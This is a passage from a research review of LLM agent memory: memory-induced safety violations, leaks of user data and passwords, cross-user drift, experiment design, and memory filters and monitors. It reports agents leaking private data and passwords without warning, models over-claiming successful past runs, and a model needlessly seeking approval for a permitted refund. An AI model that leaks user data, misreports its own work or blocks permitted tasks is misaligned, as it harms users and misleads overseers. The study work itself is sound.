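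Dabas and colleagues looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how the model's internal activity changed when the prompt explicitly told it to favour a value such as speed in all its choices. Biased memories shifted the activity in the same direction. When the researchers pushed the activity back as the model made its choice, the model returned to the correct value in 49 of 66 cases. The model seems to have treated a fact about the user as an instruction. Neutral memories of similar length had little effect, so dilution of the prompt by extra text can't explain the drift.

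Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. The problem also affects real tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly available tools as vulnerable. The researchers could produce drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools they sampled, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. One affected setting determined whether a software project was private or public.

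### More stored history, more violations

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents become less safe as ordinary records accumulate in memory. Counting violations over time wouldn't isolate the effect of memory, because the work itself may also change. When they ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from an employee of Enron, sent as the energy company approached collapse, violations mounted up both with and without memory, while the emails became more frequent and more sensitive.

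The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the amount of stored history. The agents worked as office assistants for an invented medical practice and an invented university registrar, each with about 4,000 messages, and for Enron employees. After every 200 messages, the researchers took a snapshot of the memory store and tested the agent on the same 40 requests. The snapshots were read-only, so the test requests never entered the store. They did this with eight memory designs.

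Each request also ran without memory. A violation counted as memory-induced if the response with memory was unsafe, the response without memory was safe, and the unsafe part could be traced to a retrieved record. Unsafe responses included those that leaked private information, contradicted established facts or made promises without authority. The measure was

memory-induced violation rate = requests with a memory-induced violation / all test requests

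In the two invented workplaces, the rate rose to about 0.3 to 0.5 (12 to 20 of the 40 requests) for designs that searched broadly through the history. It mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for a design that kept only recent messages and whose memory therefore soon stopped growing. Rates were lower on the Enron emails but followed the same pattern.

Designs that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text. In one example, two employees had severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000, and a summary combined these into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in neither original email.

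To test whether the order of the messages mattered, the researchers shuffled them in blocks of 50 and then individually. The rate still rose with the amount of history in most designs, but in one that arranges memories in a tree, it dropped substantially after the individual shuffle. The rise therefore came mainly from the amount of stored content rather than from a reaction to streaks, like the gambler's fallacy, which would depend on the order of events.

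### How far to trust the violation rates

These rates don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues deliberately chose requests on which at least one design had already failed in a trial run. If the trial runs used long histories, this choice could also have exaggerated the rise, because it would have favoured requests that agents fail only after a long history. However, a random set of requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates, so the selection probably didn't create the trend.

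The automated judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, also over-reported violations. A human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses and confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had found in them. For the registrar, the annotator confirmed fewer than three in ten. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these mistakes raise the measured violation rate equally at every history length and so can't produce a false trend. This is plausible for some mistakes but not all. For instance, the judge sometimes mistook a student's own record for someone else's, and a larger memory store may give it more opportunities to do so.

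Another limitation is that the measure counts the harms that memory adds but not those it prevents. If memory made ten of the 40 responses unsafe and ten others safe, the rate would be 0.25, even though the total number of unsafe responses had not changed. The annotator labeled both responses in each pair, marking 83 of the 855 responses without memory as unsafe and 177 of the 855 with it. Memory made responses less safe overall in these pairs, but the totals do not show whether the net harm grew with the history.

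Many of the harmful records were somewhat related to the request. A typical error was to confuse two similar cases, such as two patients with diabetes. Some records contained an outcome. In one example, a student asked about an application to graduate in May 2024. The agent retrieved an approval for May 2023 and told the student that the application was approved. The researchers did not repeat the request with a stored rejection in place of the approval, so we can't tell how much the earlier outcome influenced the answer.

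### Unrelated history in developer agents

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran a test in which most of the added history had nothing to do with the task. The test used two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which give agents access to a user's files and command line. Each of the 20 tasks involved a note that the agent had written to itself, such as instructions for checking that a service was working. Following the note carelessly would expose a password.

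The researchers kept the note the same and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine developer work to the agent's memory. They used unique strings as passwords, so they could detect leaks by searching the agent's responses, files and logs without relying on a judge.

Leaks became more common as the history grew in all seven combinations of model and platform. The increase was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. These rates correspond to two and six leaks out of only 20 tasks, so comparisons between individual models and platforms are uncertain. No agent warned that its actions were unsafe.

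Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two causes. A longer memory may dilute the influence of safety instructions. The memory's content may also matter, because routine talk of settings and services could make handling passwords seem normal. The experiment varied only the amount of developer history, so adding the same amount of text about cooking would help to separate the two causes.

### A warning before the agent answers

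A memory-induced violation can occur only if a harmful record reaches the context, so software can check the retrieved records before the agent responds. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that lists the people and details mentioned in the request and in each retrieved record, then looks for overlaps and mismatches. It also uses the age of the records and how closely they match the request. If it predicts a violation, the system can remove the suspect records, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

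The monitor caught 97.0% of labelled violations at the medical practice and 98.4% at the registrar. This share is known as recall. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, was much lower. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the two, of 0.692 and 0.573. Precision can be worked out from

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

This gives about 54% for the medical practice and 40% for the registrar. The true figures may be lower, because the labels came from the same overly strict process that produced the violation rates. Each false warning could also deprive the agent of a useful memory.

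The monitor might detect an agent using one patient's details in a reply to another. It would probably miss an agent scoring a grant proposal more harshly after a failed database repair, because the review might contain no details from the repair.

### One agent with several users

When several people share an agent, a sensible instruction from one can cause an error for another. Suppose a hospital employee asks how many patients came "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. If a colleague later asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent may apply the saved definition and give the wrong number.

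In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 34 such conventions in two hospital databases and a simulated workspace on the messaging service Slack. They ran GPT-4o on later users' tasks with and without the earlier exchange in its memory. Adding the exchange spoiled the result in 60% of runs with one hospital database, 71% with the other and 57% in Slack. In one of the databases, 98% of these failures were wrong answers, which a user could easily mistake for correct ones, and the rest were missing answers.

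Yang and colleagues chose later tasks that were related to the conventions and that GPT-4o had completed correctly without them, so the earlier exchange could worsen the results but not improve them. The high rates show that the problem is real, but not how common it is when people share an agent. The study varied whether specific content was present, and the earlier exchanges had all gone as the first user wanted.

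The researchers also had a model remove user-specific rules from each exchange before saving it. This cut the failure rate from 57% to 6% in Slack, but only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33% in the hospital databases. In the hospital databases, the agent also saved the code it had written, and the rules often remained in that code. For example, the model might remove an instruction to round costs from the text, but the saved code would still round them.

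Labelling memories does not fully prevent such mistakes either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), each stored preference was labelled with the user it came from, and the prompt gave priority to the current user's preferences. Agents still sometimes followed another user's naming convention when writing code. Keeping users' records apart can be more reliable, at least for privacy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with invented users in which either separate stores or an ownership check on each record stopped retrieval from returning one user's records to another. But neither measure would keep the failed database repair out of the grant review, because the same user requested both.

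## How to test for carryover of outcomes

To find out whether a failed database repair changes a grant review, an experimenter has to vary only the result of the repair. Most of the experiments described so far also varied something else, such as the wording of an error message, the length of the history or the advice in a stored note. The design below holds these fixed. It uses the repair and the review as its example, but a real test would need many pairs of tasks, because any one pair might be unusual in a way nobody noticed.

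### Two tasks with nothing in common

A failed repair can be a good reason to handle a review differently if the two tasks share a tool, a fact, a user or a standard. The experimenter should remove each link. The agent reviews the proposal without any tools, so a faulty command line cannot matter. The proposal doesn't mention databases. Different people request the two tasks, and the review comes with a complete scoring guide, so one user's taste in repair reports is irrelevant. The experimenter can also show both tasks to a few people and ask whether the result of the repair would change their score.

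Even when the earlier and later tasks are otherwise unrelated, the same agent does both, and that link is hard to remove. A failure may reasonably lower the agent's confidence in its own work, so a change in the score is easier to interpret than a change in confidence.

The experimenter can weaken this link by stating that failures come from random outages. Nakayashiki included such a statement in half of the invented jobs. In those jobs, a lesson written after a failure raised the rate of choosing the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 points in the other half. The two halves contained different jobs, so this comparison is only suggestive. Running the same jobs with and without the statement would help separate reasonable inference from error.

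### One line of feedback

In the earlier episode, the agent writes a repair script and hands it in. Someone else runs the script out of the agent's sight, so the transcript contains no log that would differ between success and failure. A coin toss then determines whether the next line is "Result: the work passed its check" or "Result: the work failed its check". In a neutral version, the line is "Result: the work awaits its check". All three versions are identical up to this line, and the request for the review follows it.

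| Arm | Earlier task | Result line |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated success | Database repair | Passed |
| Unrelated failure | Database repair | Failed |
| Neutral history | Database repair | Awaits |
| No history | None | None |
| Related success | Review of a similar proposal | Passed |
| Related failure | Review of a similar proposal | Failed |

The design pairs each outcome with both an unrelated earlier task and a related one. In the related arms, the agent had recommended funding another river study that, like the new one, sampled only one site. If that recommendation failed its check, the agent has some reason to be stricter about the new proposal.

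Comparing the neutral history with the success and failure arms shows which outcome shifted the agent's decisions. Deleting failures from real histories is not a good substitute. When Wang and colleagues deleted two failed turns from the histories of unfinished household chores, the success rate rose by 14 to 20 points, but the deletion also shortened the histories, and the test could include only runs that already contained two failures.

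To test a memory store, the experimenter lets the system write its notes as usual, then gives the review to a fresh session. The experimenter should log whether the note reached the context, because a note that is never retrieved can't have an effect. Notes written after a failure may contain different advice, so this version measures the outcome's whole effect, including any that comes through advice.

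Swapping the notes can separate their effect from that of the reported outcome. As described earlier, Nakayashiki's failure lessons had little effect on agents that were told of a success. A report of failure was not enough by itself either, since agents that were told of a failure but given a lesson from a success chose the worse tool only 0.4% of the time.

### Choice, confidence, effort and accuracy

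The main measure is whether the agent accepts or rejects the proposal. Its stated confidence can change quite differently. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, many of the larger models accepted far fewer contracts after seeing their results, but the chance of success they predicted fell much less. Measuring only the predictions would have missed most of the change.

The experimenter should ask the agent for its confidence at the moment of decision, since the gap between belief and choice in Zheng's investment game shrank when the question came earlier. Asking in separate runs is safer, because writing down an estimate may change the choice. Effort is easier to record, and both the length of the agent's reasoning and the number of calculations it checks would be suitable measures.

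Measuring accuracy requires proposals with a known right answer. The experimenter could plant a serious error in the budget of half the proposals and state in the scoring guide that such an error means rejection. Accuracy alone can miss a carryover effect, however. Suppose the agent accepts 60% of sound proposals and 40% of flawed ones after a success, but 55% and 35% after a failure. Its overall acceptance rate falls from 50% to 45%, but its accuracy stays at 60% because the extra flawed proposals it rightly rejects offset the extra sound ones it wrongly rejects.

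The test will be most sensitive with proposals that the agent accepts about half the time, because earlier outcomes hardly change its decisions in clear cases. A pilot without any history can identify these proposals. The no-history arm then needs fresh runs, since a proposal's acceptance rate in a short pilot may be near 50% partly by luck.

### What the results could look like

The table gives invented acceptance rates, in percent, for five kinds of agent.

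| Kind of agent | Unrelated success | Neutral | Unrelated failure | No history | Related success | Related failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Contrast | 45 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Length effect | 44 | 44 | 44 | 50 | 54 | 34 |
| Legitimate learning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| No response to outcomes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Assimilation and contrast move the rate in opposite directions. With a length effect, every history lowers the rate by six points, whatever its outcome. The discussion of databases in the histories could also cause that drop, so the experimenter should add a neutral history twice as long. If length is the cause, the longer history should normally lower the rate further.

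The last two agents, one that learns only from relevant outcomes and one that ignores all outcomes, look the same in every arm without a related history. GPT-4.1 barely reacted to its results in the contract experiment, so it might do well on unrelated histories just because it reacts little to any outcome. That problem would show up only in the related arms.

Combining the two effects into one score would be a mistake, because an agent with the contrast error would score higher than one that learns properly. Subtracting the unrelated gap between success and failure from the related gap gives 20 points for the agent that learns properly (20 − 0) and 30 for the agent that shows contrast (20 − (−10)).

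Planting an instruction is another way to check that a test can detect an effect, but it can mislead because an agent that ignores a crude instruction may still be affected by an outcome. Nakayashiki gave some sessions a note that told them to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never obeyed it and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, yet lessons from a chance failure swayed both models.

### How many decisions the test needs

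Suppose the true acceptance rate is 50% after a success (p₁) and 45% after a failure (p₂). The number of independent decisions needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With these rates,

n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

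Detecting a fall of 10 points would take about 385 decisions per arm, while detecting a fall of 2.5 points would take about 6,270. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free software library for this kind of calculation.

Six arms of 1,560 decisions come to 9,360 decisions for each model. This is affordable, since about 124,000 calls to 11 models cost $543 in Nakayashiki's study. A long repair transcript would make each call more expensive, though.

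Testing four measures in ten models means 40 comparisons, and about two of them would look significant by chance at the 5% level. The experimenter should therefore name the main comparison in advance and apply a stricter threshold to the rest. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main run began.

### Why repeated runs are not independent

With only 30 proposals, an experimenter could still reach 1,560 decisions by running each one 52 times in each arm. But if a proposal is weak, most of its 52 runs will reject it, so each additional run adds little information about proposals in general. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a standard correction from survey research:

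effective number = total runs / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of runs per proposal. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation that comes from differences between proposals rather than between runs of the same one. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it for two models on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. With ρ = 0.3,

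1,560 / (1 + 0.3 × 51) ≈ 96

The 1,560 runs would be worth about 96 independent decisions.

This correction applies when each arm has its own proposals. If every arm uses the same ones, the experimenter can compare each proposal with itself, and differences in quality cancel out. What remains is that some proposals may react to the failure more than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this case, which simplifies here to

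number of proposals = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

K is the number of runs per proposal in each arm, and δ is the difference to detect. σ² is the variance between runs of the same proposal, and ω² is the variance of the failure's effect across proposals. If acceptance rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, σ² is 1/6. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, ω² is 0.01.

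| Runs per proposal in each arm | Proposals needed | Total runs in two arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,077 | 2,154 |
| 10 | 136 | 2,720 |
| Unlimited | 32 | – |

Repeating runs on each proposal reduces the number of proposals needed but increases the total number of runs. However many times the runs are repeated, the test still needs at least 32 proposals. Each proposal should also have its own transcript of the earlier repair task, because a result based on a single transcript may be true only of that transcript.

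Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its outputs are, to zero reduces noise but can hide or exaggerate carryover, because the model then gives its most likely answer nearly every time. A proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a success and 60% after a failure would be accepted in both cases, hiding the effect. If the chances were 51% and 49%, the proposal would be accepted after a success and rejected after a failure, exaggerating a small difference. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

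### Changing tasks and uneven draws

In an ordinary work log, a run of hard tasks can cause both the earlier failures and the later ones, which can look like carryover. Giving every experimental arm the same probe avoids this problem. If the agent has a memory store, the experimenter should also restore the same snapshot before each probe so that one probe cannot influence the next.

Drawing outcomes without replacement creates a false pattern, as it did in the loan officers' sessions. If the experimenter allots three successes and three failures to six earlier tasks, an agent that expects a success after failing the first task will be right 60% of the time. A separate coin toss for each task removes the pattern. Drawing proposals from a small batch causes a similar problem, as in the experiment with 30 research proposals, so one probe per run is best.

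### Histories that the model does not believe

An invented history may not work as intended if the model can tell that it did not write it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise text inserted into their earlier output. The text argued for the opposite of the model's own preference on a trivial matter, such as blockbuster versus indie games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared, and never reported an insertion when there was none. Models may also react to inserted text without recognising it. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference in 28% of cases while still identifying the reply as its own.

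The outcome can affect whether a model accepts a history as its own. On real coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a past run if it had succeeded. The failure arm of a carryover experiment might therefore have a weaker effect simply because the model treats the failed repair as someone else's work. Hidden formatting can also reveal that a history is not the model's own. In one set of transcripts, the software had added invisible tags to the replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue.

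The best solution is to let the model do the repair itself, then copy the transcript and add a different result line to each copy. This way, the model has written every word attributed to it. This also avoids the problem Xu and colleagues found, where agents copied good habits from a task the researchers had written.

The result line could still be false, and the model might detect this if a plainly correct script "failed". The experimenter should therefore choose a repair whose success the model cannot determine from the transcript. A better option is to simulate a server that goes down at random when the script runs, so that the reported failure is real and the model could not have prevented it.

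### Averages across models

Opposite effects in different models can cancel out in an average. Even when the effects point the same way, the average may not describe any model well. In Nakayashiki's study, the average effect was 11.2 points, but the estimates for individual models ranged from zero (for three of them) to 35.2 points (for Qwen 3.8 Max).

The sample size calculated above therefore applies to each model separately. Conclusions about language models in general are harder to support because each model counts as one case. According to *GYROval*, standard tests on panels of 11 to 20 models give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

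### PATH-Bench

Two recent benchmarks contain parts of this design. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled which tasks came before a probe. They used 120 programming tasks and 120 tasks in which an agent uses tools over several turns. To find out which tasks help or harm one another, they showed three models one task as an example before giving them another, and measured the change in success on the second. They then labelled each effect positive, neutral or negative by majority vote among the models.

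In the main experiment, an agent attempted the probe with no experience, then again after five helpful tasks. It then did 100 more tasks, attempting the probe again after every 6 to 12 of them. In one kind of sequence, 70% of these 100 tasks were helpful to the probe, and in the other kind, 70% were harmful. The probe never entered the memory store. The researchers tested eight memory designs, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 50 sequences of each kind, with five runs per sequence.

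On the programming tasks, all eight designs scored lower at the end of a mostly harmful sequence than they had after the five helpful tasks. The drops ranged from 0.8 points to 14.3 points, with the largest for a plain similarity search. Five of the eight also scored lower at the end of a mostly helpful sequence. On the tool tasks, the changes were smaller, and harmful sequences were not consistently worse.

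A shorter test placed five tasks between probes. Helpful tasks raised the scores of all eight designs, while harmful tasks raised four and lowered four. The largest drop was 14.7 points, for similarity search. The latest five tasks also affected scores more than earlier tasks did. When helpful tasks followed harmful ones, seven of the eight designs recovered by the next probe.

In another test, the researchers put between 3 and 12 tasks directly into the context. Helpful tasks raised success by 9 to 14 points and harmful ones lowered it by 10 to 16, but tasks chosen at random changed it by less than 4. Researchers who used only random tasks could easily have concluded that earlier tasks have little effect.

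The benchmark's "forgetting" score is less reliable. It averages the drops in probe performance and counts every rise as zero, so chance alone would make the score show some forgetting.

*PATH-Bench* includes a no-history baseline and related histories, but it lacks the conditions needed to isolate the effect of an earlier outcome. It never keeps the earlier task the same while randomly reporting success or failure. It also has no neutral history of matched length and no truly unrelated history, since the history and the probe come from the same set of tasks. A "negative" task is one that lowered success when used as an example, which may happen because it is misleadingly similar to the probe. Because the benchmark scores only success, it can't detect changes in confidence or willingness to act.

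### A cost-aware test of memory

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) offers a better model for the related arms. Its agents worked in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In one episode, a user might agree on a refund but tell the agent not to issue it yet. In a later episode, the agent had to issue that refund without being told the amount. Other episodes were independent, meaning the agent could complete them without remembering anything. The study covered 23,440 episodes and recorded the cost of every memory operation.

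Two safeguards prevented false successes. An automated leak check confirmed that the required fact appeared nowhere in the later episode's instructions or starting data. The scoring also counted only changes made during that episode, because in early trials some agents had issued refunds as soon as the user mentioned them, so the later episode began with its task already done. An experiment on outcomes needs the same kind of check to ensure that a successful repair doesn't leave behind a file or setting that makes the probe easier.

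In the pilot, agents without memory completed 83% to 100% of the independent episodes but none of those that depended on an earlier fact. Memory raised success on the simplest dependent episodes by 55 to 100 percentage points. The memory designs differed more when a user had changed the fact. Across three models and three workplaces, agents using similarity search succeeded in 30% to 95% of these episodes, compared with 80% to 100% for agents using summaries that a model rewrote after each episode. Replaying past conversations in full often worked well but was never the most economical choice.

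Caution can look like a failure of memory. With the full history in its context, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of one set of tasks that the three main models always completed. It quoted the refund amount correctly from memory but asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the amount was its own earlier messages. A test of outcomes that measures only success could likewise make a more cautious agent look less capable.

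Mishra and Mishra did not randomise the outcomes of earlier episodes or include a neutral history of equal length. They also do not report whether memory changed the agents' choices in independent episodes. Someone might be able to check this from their published records, but that comparison would vary whether agents had memories, not which outcomes those memories contained. To isolate the effect of outcomes, a researcher could add a randomly chosen result to the end of an IT episode, then test the agent on an independent task from another workplace, with a different user and different tools.

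## Filtering and separating stored experience

Fresh conversations, shortened histories and monitors that withhold suspect records all work by removing history, so each can also remove useful information. For example, an agent that starts every task with an empty context and no memory store can't be influenced by a failed database repair when it reviews a grant, but it also can't remember which server holds the backups.

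### What a filter has to achieve

Suppose 30% of an agent's tasks have a relevant record in the store, and reading it raises the chance of success by 20 points. In the other 70%, the store offers only an irrelevant record, which lowers the chance of success by 5 points. If t is the share of relevant records that reach the context and f is the share of irrelevant ones that do, the average effect of memory in points is

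0.3 × t × 20 − 0.7 × f × 5

| Policy | t | f | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 1 | 1 | +2.5 points |
| Strict filter | 0.3 | 0.05 | +1.6 points |
| Accurate filter | 0.9 | 0.2 | +4.7 points |

The strict filter blocks nearly every harmful record, but it also blocks most of the useful ones, so the agent would do better with no filter.

Similarity thresholds have this problem in practice. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on PersistBench, the benchmark described earlier. Irrelevant memories influenced the answer in 56.2% of cases when the prompt listed every memory, and in 24.4% when it included only those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the question. But the models failed to make good use of a helpful memory in 71.3% of cases with the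 threshold, up from 23.3% without it.

Keeping everything can also be worse than starting with no memories. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compared agents that carried memories from household chores to science experiments, or from answering questions to checking claims, with agents that began the new tasks without any. Only two of the memory methods helped in both cases. The others had mixed results, made no difference or lowered performance.

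Developers can try to do better when the system stores a record, when it retrieves one, or when the agent uses it.

### Sorting memories by area of life

Hannoon and colleagues kept all the memories in the prompt but used a language model to sort them under headings such as health, finance and employment, instead of presenting them as one long list.

With memories sorted under eleven fixed headings, the share of cases with an irrelevant influence fell by 5.7 percentage points on average, although it rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the sorting model could add headings, the share fell for all seven models, by 8.8 points on average. The models also missed helpful memories in slightly fewer cases (20.7%, down from 23.3%).

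The gain is modest. Telling the models to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary cut the influence of irrelevant memories much further, to 28.1%, but the models then missed helpful memories in 31.6% of cases. Adding the flexible headings to that instruction lowered the two rates to 25.4% and 30.7%.

Headings work best when the memory and the question clearly belong to different areas. The database repair and the grant review would probably both be filed under employment, so the headings would do little to separate them. An agent with many work projects would need narrower headings, perhaps one for each project.

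### Grouping records by workflow

*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups records of past tasks by the steps involved rather than by topic. When a new record arrives, the system finds the four most similar ones, and a small model either adds the new record to one of their groups or starts a new group. A larger model then writes a "skill" for each group, giving general guidance without details of any particular environment.

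For a new task, the agent receives similar full records from the same environment, along with the skills of the groups those records belong to. A record of online shopping can therefore affect a Wikipedia search only through a shared skill.

The researchers built one store from about 12,500 records in ten environments, including household chores, databases and websites, and tested agents on 1,230 tasks. The table gives average scores.

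| Model | No memory | Plain similarity search | LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 28.8 | 39.2 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 42.0 | 46.5 |

Better similarity matching did not close the gap. With GPT-4o mini, a stronger embedding model raised plain search's score only to 40.6, and re-ranking the results with a second program lowered it to 37.3.

LifeMem lowered some scores, which the averages don't show. On web browsing, for example, DeepSeek scored 48.1 with no memory and 34.1 with LifeMem, so erasing all stored experience would have worked better there.

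LifeMem's lead also depended on similar tasks being grouped together, as they were in the main test. When Qiu and colleagues shuffled the tasks, LifeMem's score with GPT-4o mini fell to 39.6, barely above plain search. For DeepSeek, they report 44.3 for LifeMem and 41.1 for plain search, but the 41.1 looks like a copying error. It is identical to DeepSeek's score with no memory, and task order should hardly affect plain search, whose score with GPT-4o mini did not change at all. If plain search with DeepSeek kept its earlier score of 46.4, it beat LifeMem on the shuffled tasks. An agent that switches between unrelated tasks, such as repairing a database and reviewing a grant, is closer to the shuffled case. Holding new records back until five of the same kind had accumulated recovered a little under half of LifeMem's loss with GPT-4o mini.

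### A trained gate between the store and the agent

A relevance check can also come after the search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, built MemGate, a small neural network that adjusts the similarity score of each memory that an ordinary search returns. Its input is the embeddings of the request (q) and the memory (v). Its output is a list g of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each number in v. The software multiplies the two lists item by item, written v ⊙ g, and recalculates the similarity:

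gated similarity = q · (v ⊙ g) / (|q| × |v ⊙ g|)

For example, a query and a stored memory might have the two-number embeddings q = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.96 before gating. A gate of (1, 0.1) changes the memory's embedding to (0.8, 0.06) and lowers the similarity to about 0.66, so other memories may now rank above this one.

To train the gate, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write 1,640 examples, each with a request, a suitable memory and an unsuitable one. Training rewarded the gate for ranking the suitable memory higher and penalised it for shrinking that memory's numbers.

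With GPT-4o mini on the agent platform OpenClaw, irrelevant memories influenced 27.0% of answers without the gate and 3.5% with it. The gate also reduced how often the agent missed helpful memories, from 14.3% of cases to 6.7%. This is a much better trade-off than a similarity threshold gives, but the test judged relevance by the standard of the same source used to train the gate, a problem discussed below.

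The gate's effect was less consistent in tool-use settings, which were tested with scenarios from Dabas and colleagues. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure rate was 77% to 91% without the gate, depending on the memory system, and 26% to 29% with it, close to the 23% without memory. With GPT-4o mini on OpenClaw, the gate lowered the failure rate only from 63% to 54%, compared with 49% without memory.

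As described, MemGate ranks memories but sets no minimum score. If every candidate is irrelevant, the best of them can still reach the agent.

### When the stored procedure has the opposite goal

Two tasks can have similar descriptions but require opposite actions. Suppose an agent has to cool tin until it solidifies, and its store contains a procedure for heating tin until it melts. The two descriptions share most of their meaning, so a similarity search will probably return the heating procedure, and an agent that follows it will heat the tin instead of cooling it.

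Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STRATA*, addressed this problem in two ways. They first added tags for the application, operation and object to the similarity score:

score = 0.40 × content + 0.25 × goal + 0.30 × tags + 0.05 × words

Each term measures how well the record matches the task. The tag term is the number of shared tags divided by the number of distinct tags. If no record scores at least 0.35, the agent receives no memory.

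Suppose the heating procedure matches the cooling task at 0.9 on content, 0.8 on goal and 0.5 on words. Their tags are "heat, tin" and "cool, tin", so they share one of three distinct tags. The weighted score is 0.36 (content) + 0.20 (goal) + 0.10 (tags) + 0.025 (words) ≈ 0.69, and the procedure still passes easily. The failed database repair might not pass, because it scores only about 0.33 if it matches the proposal's data management page at 0.62 on content, 0.30 on goal and 0.10 on words, with no tags in common.

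Zhu and colleagues added contrast links for cases like the tin. A short list contains pairs of opposite operations: heat and cool, create and delete. The software links any two records whose operations form one of these pairs. When it retrieves one record, it also retrieves the other, with a warning not to confuse them. The agent with the cooling task would therefore receive both procedures and a statement that they are opposites.

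| Tasks | No contrast links | Links placed by hand | Links from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 78.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| Household chores | 89.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| Websites | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 80.6 on the science experiments with no memory, so the store did not help there without the links. The links made the least difference on website tasks, which involve few opposite operations. This pattern supports the explanation, but the science test had only 23 tasks and its store ended with four procedures. The warning may also slightly reduce performance on some tasks. On chores that involve heating an object, the full system scored 96.7 while two rival systems scored 97.1, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the warning made the agent more cautious.

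If a pair isn't on the list, there is no warning. An agent using another memory system, Hermes, scored −100 on science tasks about finding a living thing, which an agent with no memory solved. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a stored procedure with the opposite goal, but neither pair on their list would cover that conflict.

STRATA also treats records differently according to outcome. Successful tasks can become procedures, while a failed task can only add a warning to the most similar existing procedure. The warning can have little to do with that procedure. For example, a procedure for deleting emails that the user had already read received a warning about finding a manager's to-do messages before replying to them.

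### Showing failure lessons only when they apply

Even a sound lesson can do harm if the agent reads it at the wrong time. "If repeated searches find nothing, broaden the query" is good advice for an agent whose searches are failing, but it may lead an agent that already has what it needs to keep searching. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) therefore kept lessons about failure out of the context until the agent showed the same kind of failure.

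At each step, a model examines the agent's current action and its last five steps. If the model finds a problem, such as a loop or an unsupported claim, the software retrieves up to five lessons about that type of problem. Ten steps later, the model judges whether the agent has recovered, and the software saves a new lesson only if it has.

The researchers collected lessons from 50 tasks and tested Qwen3.5-9B agents on 50 others. All three versions below could detect and repair failures, and the set of lessons did not change.

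| Lessons available | Online shop (reward, 0 to 1) | Other websites (share of steps completed) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| On a matching diagnosis | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| On a matching diagnosis, plus the full set always in context | 0.296 | 0.599 |

Keeping the full set in context removed 60% of the lessons' benefit in the shop and 44% on the other websites. Part of the drop may be due to the longer context.

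In another test, Ji and colleagues copied agents at 200 points where the system had diagnosed a failure, then helped one copy and left the other alone. The helped copy recovered in 60.5% of cases and the other in 33.5%. The helped copy scored higher than the other in 74 cases and lower in 25. But help at the wrong moment did harm. When the system didn't check whether the agent needed help, the shop reward was 0.136, below the 0.170 of an agent that got no help.

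With this design, a lesson from the failed repair would stay out of the grant review unless the agent began to fail in a similar way. But the system manages only lessons about failure, so a record of the repair in the conversation or in an ordinary memory store would still reach the agent.

### Adapting a successful record to the current task

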